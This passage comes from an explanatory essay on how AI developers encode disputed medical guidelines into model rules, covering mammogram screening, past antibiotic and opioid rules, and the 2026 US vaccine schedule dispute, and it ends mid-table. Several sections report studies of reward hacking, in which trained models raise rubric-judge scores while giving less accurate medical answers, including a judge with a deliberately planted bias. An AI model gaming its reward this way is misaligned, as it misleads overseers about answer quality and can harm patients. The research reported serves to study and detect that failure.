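The Model Spec's new text on human agency is more useful here. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made. This is close to shared decision-making between doctor and patient.

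Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. In one that KIberblick describes, an AI agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, whereas an example about mammograms would have forced OpenAI to take a position on conflicting guidelines. OpenAI said in March that it wanted the document to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language."

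### Anthropic's preference for judgment

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company generally prefers to develop good values and judgment in the model, and it reserves absolute rules for a few extreme dangers. It accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, but argues that they can't anticipate every situation and that training on a badly fitting rule can teach the wrong lesson. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model that learned to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the person might generalize that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs.

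The constitution also provides for more specific guidelines, which correct Claude when it misapplies the broad principles or give it specialized knowledge. If a guideline conflicts with the constitution, the constitution takes precedence. One of the constitution's examples is a guideline that clarifies where to draw the line on medical, legal or psychological advice if Claude is being too cautious. The example only names the subject, so it doesn't show what Claude should tell a 42-year-old about mammograms or which doctors Anthropic consulted.

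OpenAI's March post makes a good argument against relying on judgment alone: intelligence doesn't determine what trade-offs a model should make between values. For mammograms, the model would have to get those trade-offs from its training or from the woman herself. If they came from training, somebody's view would still decide the answer, and outsiders would find that view harder to locate and criticize than a written rule.

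The two companies may be closer than this suggests, since OpenAI now emphasizes judgment and Anthropic writes specific guidelines. Mowshowitz, however, still sees the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and thinks its contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened. For guideline conflicts, whether the detailed guidance is public matters more than this difference, and both companies keep much of it internal.

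### Google and Microsoft

Google's public policy guidelines for its Gemini app prohibit medical information that conflicts with established medical consensus or evidence-based practice and could cause serious harm. This rule covers a false cancer cure, but not whether to start mammograms at 40 or 45, because there is no consensus on that.

Microsoft announced in October 2025 that its Copilot assistant would base health answers on credible sources such as Harvard Health, a publisher at Harvard Medical School. Choosing a publisher is simpler than writing a rule for each dispute, but it leaves that publisher's editors to choose between guidelines. Microsoft also published a general rulebook for its AI in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

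### What "evidence-based" means in California's law

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must publish its details on their websites. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

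The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." This wording applies to measurement, so it doesn't require the chatbot's replies to follow any clinical guideline. The law also doesn't name a questionnaire, a professional body or a minimum standard of evidence.

An operator could start from the Columbia scale, a series of direct questions about suicidal thoughts and behavior, or from the single question on the subject in the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire. Researchers have studied both extensively as questions that patients answer, not as ways to interpret remarks in a chat. To detect suicidal thoughts in ordinary conversation, an operator would probably have clinicians label sample chats, then train software to match the labels. If the clinicians disagreed as often as OpenAI's did, the operator would again have to decide whose labels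 count as correct.

Evidence that a method detects suicidal thoughts also doesn't show that using it saves lives. In 2023, the USPSTF found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening adults for suicide risk. A company could satisfy the law's wording with a well-tested questionnaire and still not know whether its chatbot should ask every user its questions. From July 2027, operators must report their detection and response protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. The office will post data from the reports online, which may let outsiders compare how companies have interpreted "evidence-based."

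## What goes wrong when one school's view is treated as the truth?

Long before chatbots existed, American hospitals, insurers and states turned guidelines into fixed rules. Researchers later measured some of the effects, which give a rough idea of what might happen when a developer turns guidelines into fixed rules for a model.

### Antibiotics within four hours

Pneumonia can kill an older patient within days, so hospitals try to give antibiotics early. Houck, Bratzler and colleagues (2004), in *Timing of antibiotic administration and outcomes for Medicare patients*, examined the records of 18,209 Americans over 65 who were hospitalized with pneumonia in 1998 and 1999. Among patients who had not taken antibiotics before arriving, 11.6% of those who got a dose within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those who waited longer. This wasn't a randomized trial, so the faster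 hospitals may have been better in other ways, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were.

The Infectious Diseases Society of America recommended a four-hour limit in its 2003 guideline. In 2004 the federal standard for hospitals dropped from eight hours to four, a change that NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, called inexplicable. Hospitals' results became public, and some insurers tied payments to them.

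Everyone in Houck's study had pneumonia, but a doctor in an emergency department who sees someone with a cough and a fever doesn't yet know whether they have it. In *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008), Wachter and colleagues warn against extending results from diagnosed patients to undiagnosed ones, as the rule did. The scoring made this worse. According to *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009), a hospital's score was the share of patients discharged with a pneumonia diagnosis who had received antibiotics in time. Doctors therefore lowered the score if they waited for a clear X-ray and gave the first dose in the fifth hour, but not if they gave antibiotics to someone who turned out to have heart failure.

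*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis in early 2003 and early 2005. The share who got antibiotics within four hours rose from 53.8% to 65.8%, while the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 75.9% to 58.9%. Deaths didn't change significantly.

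*Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) found that at another hospital, the odds that a patient admitted for pneumonia met the diagnostic criteria for it were 39% lower after the limit dropped to four hours. The average wait for the first dose fell only from 167 minutes to 158. Wrong diagnoses can also harm patients. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*, a study of 17,290 patients in Michigan, found that 12% had been treated for pneumonia inappropriately. In that group, a full course of antibiotics was associated with side effects.

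National data look more reassuring. *Reporting Hospitals’ Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* covers 13,042 emergency visits for breathing problems before and after the scores became public. Pneumonia diagnoses (10% and 11% of visits) and antibiotic use (34% and 35%) hardly changed. But the data couldn't show whether the diagnoses were right, or which hospitals had money at stake. An earlier study of hospitals whose payments depended on their scores found more unneeded antibiotic use at those with high scores. The harm probably occurred in some hospitals but not in many others.

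The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, later extended the limit to six hours and excluded uncertain diagnoses. The Infectious Diseases Society dropped the time limit and asked only that patients get their first dose in the emergency department.

### Hard limits on opioid doses

In 2016, after years of rising overdose deaths, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published 12 recommendations on opioid painkillers for chronic pain. CDC (2016) put 11 of them in category A, meaning that most patients should receive the recommended action, although none was backed by the best type of evidence. Doses were given in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), a common scale for different opioids. According to CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors should reassess treatment before raising a dose to 50 MME a day, and avoid or carefully justify an increase to 90.

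Other panels had set different cutoffs. *Healthcare provider knowledge, attitudes, beliefs, and practices surrounding the prescription of opioids* cites a review of 13 guidelines from 2007 to 2013, which advised against high doses, with cutoffs ranging from 90 to 200 mg a day.

Insurers and states then turned the advice into limits. *Commercial and public payer opioid analgesic prescribing policies* compares eight payers. One public payer set a daily limit of 45 MME in March 2016, the month the guideline came out. Three commercial insurers later chose 50 MME, one of them only for short-acting drugs. The other four payers had limits of 90 MME or more at the end of 2018. Some states went as low as 30 MME, according to *Toward Safer Opioid Prescribing in HIV care (TOWER)*.

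*CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022) lists other ways policies went beyond the 2016 text. The 10% figure below comes from *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy*.

| What the 2016 guideline advised | What some states, insurers and clinics did |
|---|---|
| Think hard before *raising* a dose to 50 or 90 MME | Set a ceiling for everyone, including patients already above it |
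| Reduce doses slowly, by about 10% a week | Cut doses quickly or stopped them |
| Leave out cancer, palliative and end-of-life care | Applied the limits to those patients too |
| Treat the recommendations as voluntary | Wrote limits into law and pharmacy policy |

Dowell had also worked on the 2016 guideline. O'Reilly reports in *How the CDC’s opioid prescribing guidance went astray* that she and two co-authors of that guideline objected to "hard limits and abrupt tapering." The 2022 revision warns against applying its recommendations as "inflexible standards of care" and links misuse of the earlier version to untreated pain, withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behavior.

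In *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022) estimated how much harm lower doses did, using insurance records of patients who had taken at least 50 MME a day for six months and showed no signs of misuse. Over about the next ten months, 0.96% of patients on a stable dose had an overdose or a suicidal crisis, compared with 1.10% of those whose dose went down, a difference of about 1.5 per 1,000 patients. The increase appeared only in people who had been taking 90 MME or more, the group that most of the limits affected. However, more than half of the records date from before 2016, so the study measures what happens when doses fall for any reason.

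*Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect, with overdose or withdrawal 57% more common one to two years after a dose reduction began than before it. A Canadian study, *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, found no such link in people without opioid addiction, but about 70% of its patients took less than 50 MME.

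The 2016 guideline probably also did good. Opioid prescribing had been falling since 2012 and fell faster after the guideline came out, including the riskiest kinds. The number of Americans who reported misusing prescription opioids dropped from 12.5 million in 2015 to 9.7 million in 2019. Nobody can say how much of these declines were due to the hard limits and how much would have happened with the guideline alone.

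### What changes when the rule is inside a model

The eight payers set different limits on different dates, so some patients avoided the strictest limits and researchers could compare them with patients who didn't. An update to a popular model reaches all its users at about the same time, so researchers can't make that kind of comparison unless the developer keeps some users on the old version.

People could also see the older rules. A patient whose pharmacist refuses to fill a prescription knows that something has changed and can complain, and criticism from doctors helped change the four-hour limit. The 42-year-old who is told she can wait until 50 gets a fluent, reasonable answer, and she has no reason to complain because she doesn't know that the American College of Radiology recommends starting at 40.

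Training can then strengthen the preference. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) argues that once an AI judge's scores decide how a model is trained or which version is deployed, the judge has become part of the intervention it was supposed to measure. The model gets better at whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. The same happens without training if a team tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores highest.

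### Higher scores, worse answers

Reward hacking is when a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on medical questions, with an accurate judge scoring its answers against rubrics. Three leading models from different companies then compared its answers with those of the untrained version. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it.

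Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics caused this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% went to checking facts or penalizing unwanted material, so a longer list of facts could raise the score even if some were wrong. A cheaper, weaker judge added its own errors. Late in training, all three leading models rejected 65% of the points that the medical model had newly earned from that judge, up from 39% near the start.

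*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar reversal and attributes it to rewards that add up points. With such a reward, as in the formula for the 42-year-old's rubric, a model can miss the decision that matters and make up the lost points with easier advice. After this kind of training, a small model's score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which assess whether the answer gets the decision right for that user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

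The researchers could see the incentive before any training, when they edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need did not lower the reward, just as the hospitals had faced no penalty for giving an unneeded antibiotic. When the researchers changed the reward so that criteria counted only in groups, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below where it had started. Models did the scoring in both studies, so neither shows what clinicians would have thought of the answers.

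In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in the judge and observed its effect on training. Their small model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with an ordinary judge. When the judge also gave a bonus to answers that contained self-praise, the trained model scored 36.1. Some planted preferences did less damage, and the model never picked up a preference for a particular format in the medical runs. Models tended to pick up a preference sooner when the favored feature already appeared more often in good answers.

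That pattern could matter for mammograms. If the better answers in a training run also happen to recommend starting at 40, a judge's slight preference for that age might spread quickly. This is a guess, because none of these experiments planted a medical opinion. But a rubric line that names one school's advice can have an effect without any hidden bias, because it rewards agreement directly.

Judges may also overlook what a one-sided answer leaves out. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs had to distinguish a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. The judges did little better than chance, even when told to check for completeness. They improved somewhat when they had to look for each fact separately. An answer that never mentions the other school has a similar omission, so a judge given only a general instruction to reward balance will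 probably miss it.

### The argument against choosing one school

The worry behind all this can be written as an argument with five premises:

1. On some questions, competent professionals who know the evidence hold different positions, and the evidence doesn't show that one of them is right for everyone.
2. If a developer makes one position the ground truth on such a question, training and testing treat the others as mistakes.
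3. The model then gives that position to every user, including people whom another would suit better.
4. Those users can't tell that anyone made a choice, and the developer's tests won't reveal it because they depend on the same choice.
5. A developer shouldn't make a hidden choice like this for people without a good reason to prefer one position.

It follows that the developer shouldn't treat one position as the truth on these questions.

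The example of the invented rubric makes premise 2 hard to dispute. Premise 4 has exceptions, because a user can ask whether doctors disagree and outsiders can test the model against other guidelines. But they would have to suspect a disagreement first.

The hospital and opioid cases only partly support premise 3, because neither rule came from backing the wrong side in a dispute. Both began as reasonable advice that was later applied without its original conditions, which hurt people it was never meant for. A model that encodes one school makes a similar mistake when it recommends the same starting age for screening to a woman who dreads cancer and a woman who dreads a needless biopsy, though the harm might be much smaller.

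Premise 5 is a value judgment. Any default is a choice, as a developer could point out, because the model has to give some answer. But the default can be to tell the woman that medical bodies disagree, which adds a few sentences for her to read.

### The case for a single standard

Leaving decisions to individual judgment harms patients too. Dowell and colleagues report that opioid prescribing varies between states and specialties in ways that patients' health doesn't explain. Black patients receive lower doses than white patients, and racial differences in pain care remain after researchers account for patients' needs and preferences. A model that decided every case by its own judgment might learn these differences from its training data, and a clear rule would at least make such differences easier to find.

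National standards have also coincided with large improvements. *Accountability Measures* (Chassin, Loeb and colleagues, 2010) describes what happened after American hospitals had to report how often they gave recommended care. The share of eligible heart attack patients who went home with a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, rose from 87.3% in 2002 to 98.3% in 2009. Across all the measures that Chassin and colleagues considered sound, performance rose from 81.8% to 95.4%, and the gaps between hospitals narrowed. Nearly every hospital took part, so there was no comparison group. Several of the paper's authors also worked for the Joint Commission, which ran the program. Still, they knew of no other national data on quality with results as high or as even.

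They don't think every guideline deserves this treatment. A measure should meet four conditions:

- more than one good study shows that the care improves patients' outcomes
- the measure captures whether patients really received the care
- few other steps have to go right before the patient benefits
- the measure is unlikely to cause harm of its own

By their count, 22 of 28 national measures passed. The antibiotic deadline failed because it could cause harm. A measure of whether heart failure patients received instructions before going home failed because hospitals could satisfy it by ticking a box, and their scores had no relation to how many patients were readmitted. A judge that awards a point whenever an answer mentions false alarms has much the same weakness.

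The rubric line "advises a mammogram every two years, starting now" would have trouble meeting the first condition, because the trials of women in their 40s were inconclusive. The beta-blocker standard passed in 2010, but in 2024 REDUCE-AMI, a trial of about 5,000 heart attack patients whose hearts still pumped normally, found that the drugs didn't reduce deaths or further heart attacks. A developer who encodes a single standard needs to set a date for reviewing it.

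A single standard is also easier to test. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to 124 consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. If specialists differ that much, a developer who accepts any defensible answer may have trouble recognizing a bad one. This is a real drawback, but a test can be clear without naming one starting age, because a judge can also check whether an answer correctly states what two organizations recommend.

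### What about schools that are wrong?

Some minority positions are mistaken, and an argument for protecting every dissenter would protect those positions too. Opioids are a good test case. From the 1990s, prominent pain specialists argued that doctors could safely prescribe them for years to people with chronic pain. Dowell and colleagues note that most placebo-controlled trials had lasted less than six weeks and that there was very little evidence of benefit beyond a year. Between 1999 and 2010, opioid prescribing in the United States rose fourfold, and overdose deaths involving prescription opioids rose by roughly the same factor. SPACE, a year-long trial published in 2018, found opioids no better than other drugs at improving function in people with chronic back pain or arthritis.

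The five-premise argument doesn't apply today to the school that favors routine opioid use for chronic pain, because premise 1 is false in its case. The evidence is against that practice, so a model shouldn't present it as one respectable view among several.

In 2005 the same judgment would have been harder. The school had eminent supporters and many doctors followed it, so a developer who went by the number of supporters might have made its view the ground truth. The developer would have done better to ask what evidence supported the specific promise. Supporters promised years of relief but had only weeks of data. An English court applying *Bolitho* could also have asked about that gap. The case for letting a woman in her 40s decide about mammograms is less vulnerable to a question about evidence, because it depends mostly on values.

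But refuting one of a school's claims doesn't settle the others. Saying that doctors shouldn't start most people with chronic pain on long-term opioids doesn't imply that a patient who has taken them for ten years should have her dose cut. The hard limits treated these as the same question. A model trained on a rule such as "discourage long-term opioids" could make the same mistake when a patient asks whether to reduce a stable dose, and the results from Larochelle and colleagues suggest that people on the highest doses would be most at risk.

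### The missing evidence on patients

Neither Mahmoud's study nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured harm to patients, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out. Both rewarded long checklists, which isn't the same as rewarding one side of an unresolved dispute. The claim that encoding one school's view would hurt patients therefore depends on an analogy with hospital and insurance rules and on laboratory evidence that training amplifies what a judge rewards. That is enough to justify caution, but not to estimate how many people would be worse off.

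A direct test would randomly assign women to one of two models that differ only in this respect. One would advise every woman to start mammograms at 40, and the other would explain the disagreement and help her choose. Any difference in deaths from breast cancer would take decades to appear, but within weeks researchers could find out whether the women knew they had a choice and whether their decisions matched what they had said they cared about.

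## What should a model say when government and professional bodies disagree?

A developer that doesn't want to choose between schools of thought could have its model follow official government advice, but the model's answers would then change whenever that advice did. American advice on childhood vaccines changed in January 2026 and changed back ten weeks later, although the diseases and the vaccines were the same. The rule is still easy to write and test, and public bodies answer to courts and voters.

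### How the US vaccine schedule split

CDC, the federal agency which issued the 2016 opioid guideline, has published a yearly schedule of recommended childhood vaccines since 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) explains that a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), usually voted on each update before CDC's director decided whether to adopt it.

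In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. Many of their replacements had long been critical of vaccines, according to *Our Courts Are Deciding the Future of Childhood Vaccines*, from the advocacy group Families USA. The new panel changed the advice on COVID-19 vaccines in September, and in December it withdrew the recommendation that every newborn get a hepatitis B shot.

That month President Trump told health officials to compare the American schedule with those of other developed countries. On January 5, 2026, CDC's acting director approved a new schedule without consulting ACIP. CDC had recommended vaccinating all children against 17 diseases, and the new schedule reduced that number to 11 (Mosbergen, 2026, *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*). CDC kept every vaccine on the schedule, but it recommended some only for children at high risk and moved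 others to "shared clinical decision-making," in which parents and a clinician decide together.

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) published its own vaccine schedule on January 26, its first break with the CDC in 30 years, according to *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule* (Becker's Hospital Review). *Proposed Revision of the Federal Child and Adolescent Immunization Schedule* (Campos-Outcalt, 2026), a practice alert for family doctors, describes the AAP schedule as essentially the one ACIP last endorsed in 2024.

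| Vaccine | CDC, January 2026 | AAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | At birth if the mother is infected or her status is unknown; otherwise a shared decision, from 2 months | All newborns, with two more doses by 6 months |
| Hepatitis A | Children at high risk; a shared decision for others | All children, two doses starting at 12–23 months |
| Rotavirus | Shared decision | All infants, from 2 months |
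| Influenza | Shared decision | All children, yearly from 6 months |
| COVID-19 | Shared decision | All children aged 6–23 months |
| Meningococcal ACWY | Those at high risk; a shared decision for others | All adolescents, at 11–12 and again at 16 |
| HPV | One dose | Two doses if started at 9–14, three if started later |

Most of these entries come from *Understanding the 2026 Childhood Vaccination Schedules* (Hasan, 2026), a physician's teaching page. The AAP's age range for COVID-19 vaccination comes from Mosbergen, because Hasan lists the vaccine as routine for all eligible children from six months.

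The secondary sources also disagree about what CDC changed. Mosbergen counts the shot against RSV, a virus that can cause serious lung infections in babies, among six vaccines that CDC stopped recommending for all children. Campos-Outcalt's six include meningococcal ACWY instead. The Congressional Research Service found that CDC had moved the RSV shot to a different category but still recommended it for the same babies. A developer who built a conflict registry from a news article could easily record a nonexistent dispute over RSV and miss the one over meningococcal ACWY.

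### Which schedule is in force?

The AAP and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 ACIP members and the new panel's votes. YubaNet reported that he called the decision to bypass ACIP "an abandonment of the technical knowledge and expertise embodied by that committee." The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) explains that the ruling is preliminary. Murphy found that the groups were likely to win, and the case continues.

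The ruling restored the federal schedule from mid-2025, which the Congressional Research Service dates to May and Mosbergen dates to July. That schedule agrees with the AAP's on most vaccines. The main exception is COVID-19, where Mosbergen reports that the restored schedule leaves the decision to vaccinate healthy children to families and their doctors.

Trump has continued to press for the January changes. In May he signed an order that made the assessment behind them a "guiding resource" for the government. In August he signed another, which called for fewer routine vaccines and for three separate shots in place of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Dorit Reiss, a vaccine law expert, told Mosbergen that an executive order can't change the schedule by itself. The separate shots aren't sold in the United States and would take years to arrive, according to Contemporary Pediatrics'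 *The unharmonious 2026 child and adolescent immunization schedule* (2026).

The government appealed only the block on the 13 appointees, not the suspension of the schedule. Its lawyers complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system." *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that at a hearing on October 6, the chief judge of the appeals court said Murphy hadn't explained why he was entitled to block the appointees. ACIP had not met since the March ruling. If the government wins, Kennedy could rebuild the panel, which could vote for the January changes again.

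### Whom doctors and states follow

Many states acted before the courts ruled. At least 28 state health departments said they would follow the AAP, according to Becker's. *Trump executive order directs CDC to 'realign' childhood vaccine recommendations*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, puts the number at 23 or more, plus Washington, DC. Some states had already formed alliances to issue joint advice, such as the West Coast Health Alliance of California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii.

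John Snyder, a pediatrician in Amherst, Massachusetts, had relied on the CDC for 30 years, reading its weekly outbreak reports and sending worried parents to its website. *Pediatricians and health departments sidestep Trump’s CDC on vaccine guidance* (PhillyVoice, 2026), a KFF Health News story, reports that many doctors now consider the agency unreliable. Some have started their own vaccine education, at times with local health departments. The same reporter's earlier version for NPR, *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* (Brown, 2026), adds that some pediatricians send patients to other authoritative websites, including their own. A model that searches the web may therefore no longer find the advice a child's own doctor gives on the site that ranks as most official.

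### The evidence each side cites

Two federal health officials, Tracy Beth Høeg and Martin Kulldorff, compiled the assessment behind the January schedule. They compared the United States with 20 other developed countries, all of which recommend vaccines against the same ten diseases. They argued that leaving the remaining vaccines to individual decisions could restore public trust. They also wanted more placebo-controlled trials, because they considered the risks of vaccines poorly understood.

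The Congressional Research Service found little support for much of this. The assessment doesn't define what counts as a comparable country, contains little about how common these diseases are in the United States, and cites no evidence that the new categories would raise vaccination rates. Placebo trials are often unethical when an effective vaccine exists, so researchers commonly compare a new vaccine with an old one. Of the main trials behind vaccines licensed between 2010 and mid-2020, 95% had a comparison group of some kind. The worry about safety does have some basis. Independent reviews have found too little evidence to judge whether vaccines cause certain rare reactions, and in 2013 the Institute of Medicine asked for more research on the schedule as a whole.

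The AAP's position is that the cuts were not based on new scientific evidence, as O'Leary tells parents in *What is the difference between the AAP immunization recommendations and other vaccine schedules*. Supporters of the older schedule also point to the fall in disease after each vaccine was introduced. Reported acute hepatitis B, for example, fell by 75%, from 8.5 to 2.1 cases per 100,000 people, according to Campos-Outcalt. About 90% of infected infants develop a chronic infection, compared with under 5% of people infected at age five or older, which is a strong reason to vaccinate at birth. Campos-Outcalt disclosed a financial relationship with the vaccine maker CSL Seqirus that began after he wrote the alert, but these figures come from older CDC publications.

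Rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in young children, is a closer case. Before the vaccine, it put 55,000 to 70,000 American children under five in the hospital each year and killed 20 to 60. An analysis found that by 2017 vaccination had cut rotavirus hospital stays by a median of 80%. Denmark left the vaccine out of its program, which aims to prevent death and lasting harm. The country had more than a thousand hospital stays a year from rotavirus but only about one death every five years. Finland, Norway and Sweden had a similar amount of disease and recommended the vaccine to all infants because it keeps children out of the hospital.

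The Danish choice is defensible, and an American panel could make the same one, but it would first have to show that sick babies get treatment as reliably in the United States as in Denmark. The January assessment contained almost nothing on access to American health care.

### A chatbot limited to official sources

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov with an AI chatbot, promising "simple answers only from official government sources." Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) reports that the chatbot got some right and some wrong. Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

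A library with a single publisher has this weakness in any dispute, as the British system that searches only NICE guidelines showed. With America.gov, the publisher is also a party to the dispute. Gounder reports that on launch day Kennedy praised AI as a source of second opinions "much better informed than any doctor in the country." A chatbot that draws only on his department's pages can't give a second opinion on the department's advice.

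Even restricting a model to government sources doesn't produce a single answer. The Congressional Research Service, which criticized the January assessment, is an official source, and so are the state health departments that follow the AAP. CDC's website still gave the reasons for the older recommendations in the summer of 2026, as Campos-Outcalt points out, so the model's answer could depend on which page its search returned.

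In February 2025, before the vaccine schedules split, researchers put ten questions in each of five subjects, including vaccines, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek. About half of the answers were inaccurate or incomplete, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Vaccines were one of the better subjects, with 22% of answers rated problematic, and the chatbots refused only two of 250 prompts, epocrates reports. Those models are long out of date. The audit checked answers against accepted science, so it can't show what a chatbot does when CDC and the AAP disagree. A test of that would have to check whether the reply identifies the schedule in force and mentions the other one.

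### Why the simple rules fail

Suppose a developer had trained a model in January to follow CDC. In February, it would have told the parents of a healthy two-month-old that rotavirus vaccination was a decision to make with their doctor. A court suspended that advice on March 16. The model should then have told parents that CDC recommends the vaccine for every infant, but it would have kept giving the suspended advice unless someone had updated it.

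Following the AAP would have avoided this. Its schedule continues recommendations that ACIP had reviewed under the old process, and the family physicians' academy endorsed it. But the AAP is also the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against the government, and the public can't vote its leaders out. A rule to always follow the AAP would include no check for the AAP's mistakes, and respected specialists have been badly wrong before, as they were about opioids. The rule also wouldn't work for mammograms, because the professional societies disagree with one another about them.

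A developer could rely on evidence reviews instead of organizations. That works for factual questions, such as whether rotavirus vaccination prevents hospital stays, but the Nordic countries show that similar facts can support different policies. Someone also has to decide what counts as a review. The government called its January document a scientific assessment, but Campos-Outcalt notes that the announcement didn't describe the methodology. By the standard definition, a systematic review needs methods chosen in advance, so a developer could exclude the document without judging its conclusions.

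The state where a user lives matters for practical questions, such as which vaccines a school requires. In some states, the federal recommendations also affect which shots a pharmacist may give. But the user's state has little effect on whether a baby would benefit from a vaccine. If the model based its medical advice on state policy, families with similar babies could get opposite answers because they live in different states. In many chats, the model wouldn't have this information anyway.

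The remaining option is to report the split and explain where the evidence lies. Without the explanation, two positions described at equal length can look equally well supported. "It's your decision, and here is what to weigh" is a fair summary of a close question for the 42-year-old asking about mammograms, but for rotavirus it is the position CDC took in January. ACIP had previously reserved shared decisions for vaccines that would help some individuals but would probably make little difference to the population. A model that learned to treat every disagreement as a personal choice would therefore favor the January schedule's position, even if no one intended it. Its answers would also leave out the effects on other people, such as adults who catch hepatitis A from children.

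If the mother of a newborn asked about the hepatitis B shot, a good reply would start with the AAP's recommendation to give a dose within 24 hours of birth. It would then mention that a federal panel voted in December 2025 to drop the universal birth dose, but that a court suspended the vote in March. It would end with how often infected infants develop chronic disease. Four or five sentences are enough to explain what she should do and why she may have heard different advice.

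### May a company contradict a public body?

The published specifications allow models to do this to some extent. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies, and it warns against false balance. OpenAI's rule to emphasize the best-supported factual positions ranks them by evidence rather than by who holds them, and OpenAI's newer instruction to follow professional norms would favor the AAP here. Google's rule against contradicting established medical consensus is harder to apply because it doesn't specify whether a consensus among doctors still counts when the government rejects it.

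A company can't make the practice legitimate just by permitting it in its own document. Voters can replace a president, and the AAP could sue the CDC for ignoring its own procedures. Parents have no comparable way to challenge a rule inside a chatbot, which may reach more of them than any health department. A company that got used to correcting the government about vaccines might also do it on questions where its own judgment was worse, or where it had money at stake.

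This is a good reason to limit what the model does, but not to have it repeat official advice without comment. A model that accurately reports the federal position, its legal status and the AAP's objection hasn't overruled anyone. It comes closer to doing so when it adds that the evidence favors one side. Still, pediatricians make that judgment every day, and the Congressional Research Service criticized the assessment on behalf of Congress. A company can make its own judgment easier to challenge by publishing its criteria in advance and applying them to every organization. The criteria might include whether the body published its methods, consulted the experts it normally consults, and relied on evidence about the country it was advising.

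The January schedule does badly on all three questions, but a later one might not. Contemporary Pediatrics reports that ACIP's revised charter directs the panel to consider alternatives to vaccination, such as dietary supplements, for people who can't or won't be vaccinated. In August, Kennedy's department asked the public about new categories such as "recommended, but not during infancy." If a lawfully appointed panel reviewed American data on rotavirus, published its methods and adopted Denmark's priorities, the model should present the result as a serious position that differs from the AAP's mainly on values. If the same panel withdrew the hepatitis B birth dose without new evidence on chronic infection, the model should still tell parents that the evidence favors giving the dose at birth.

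## How can a conflict between guidelines be written as a behavior rule?

A behavior rule for a disputed question has to cover both what the model recommends and how it handles the disagreement. A developer can choose from seven kinds of rule and combine them.

| Kind of rule | Example | Conflicts it suits |
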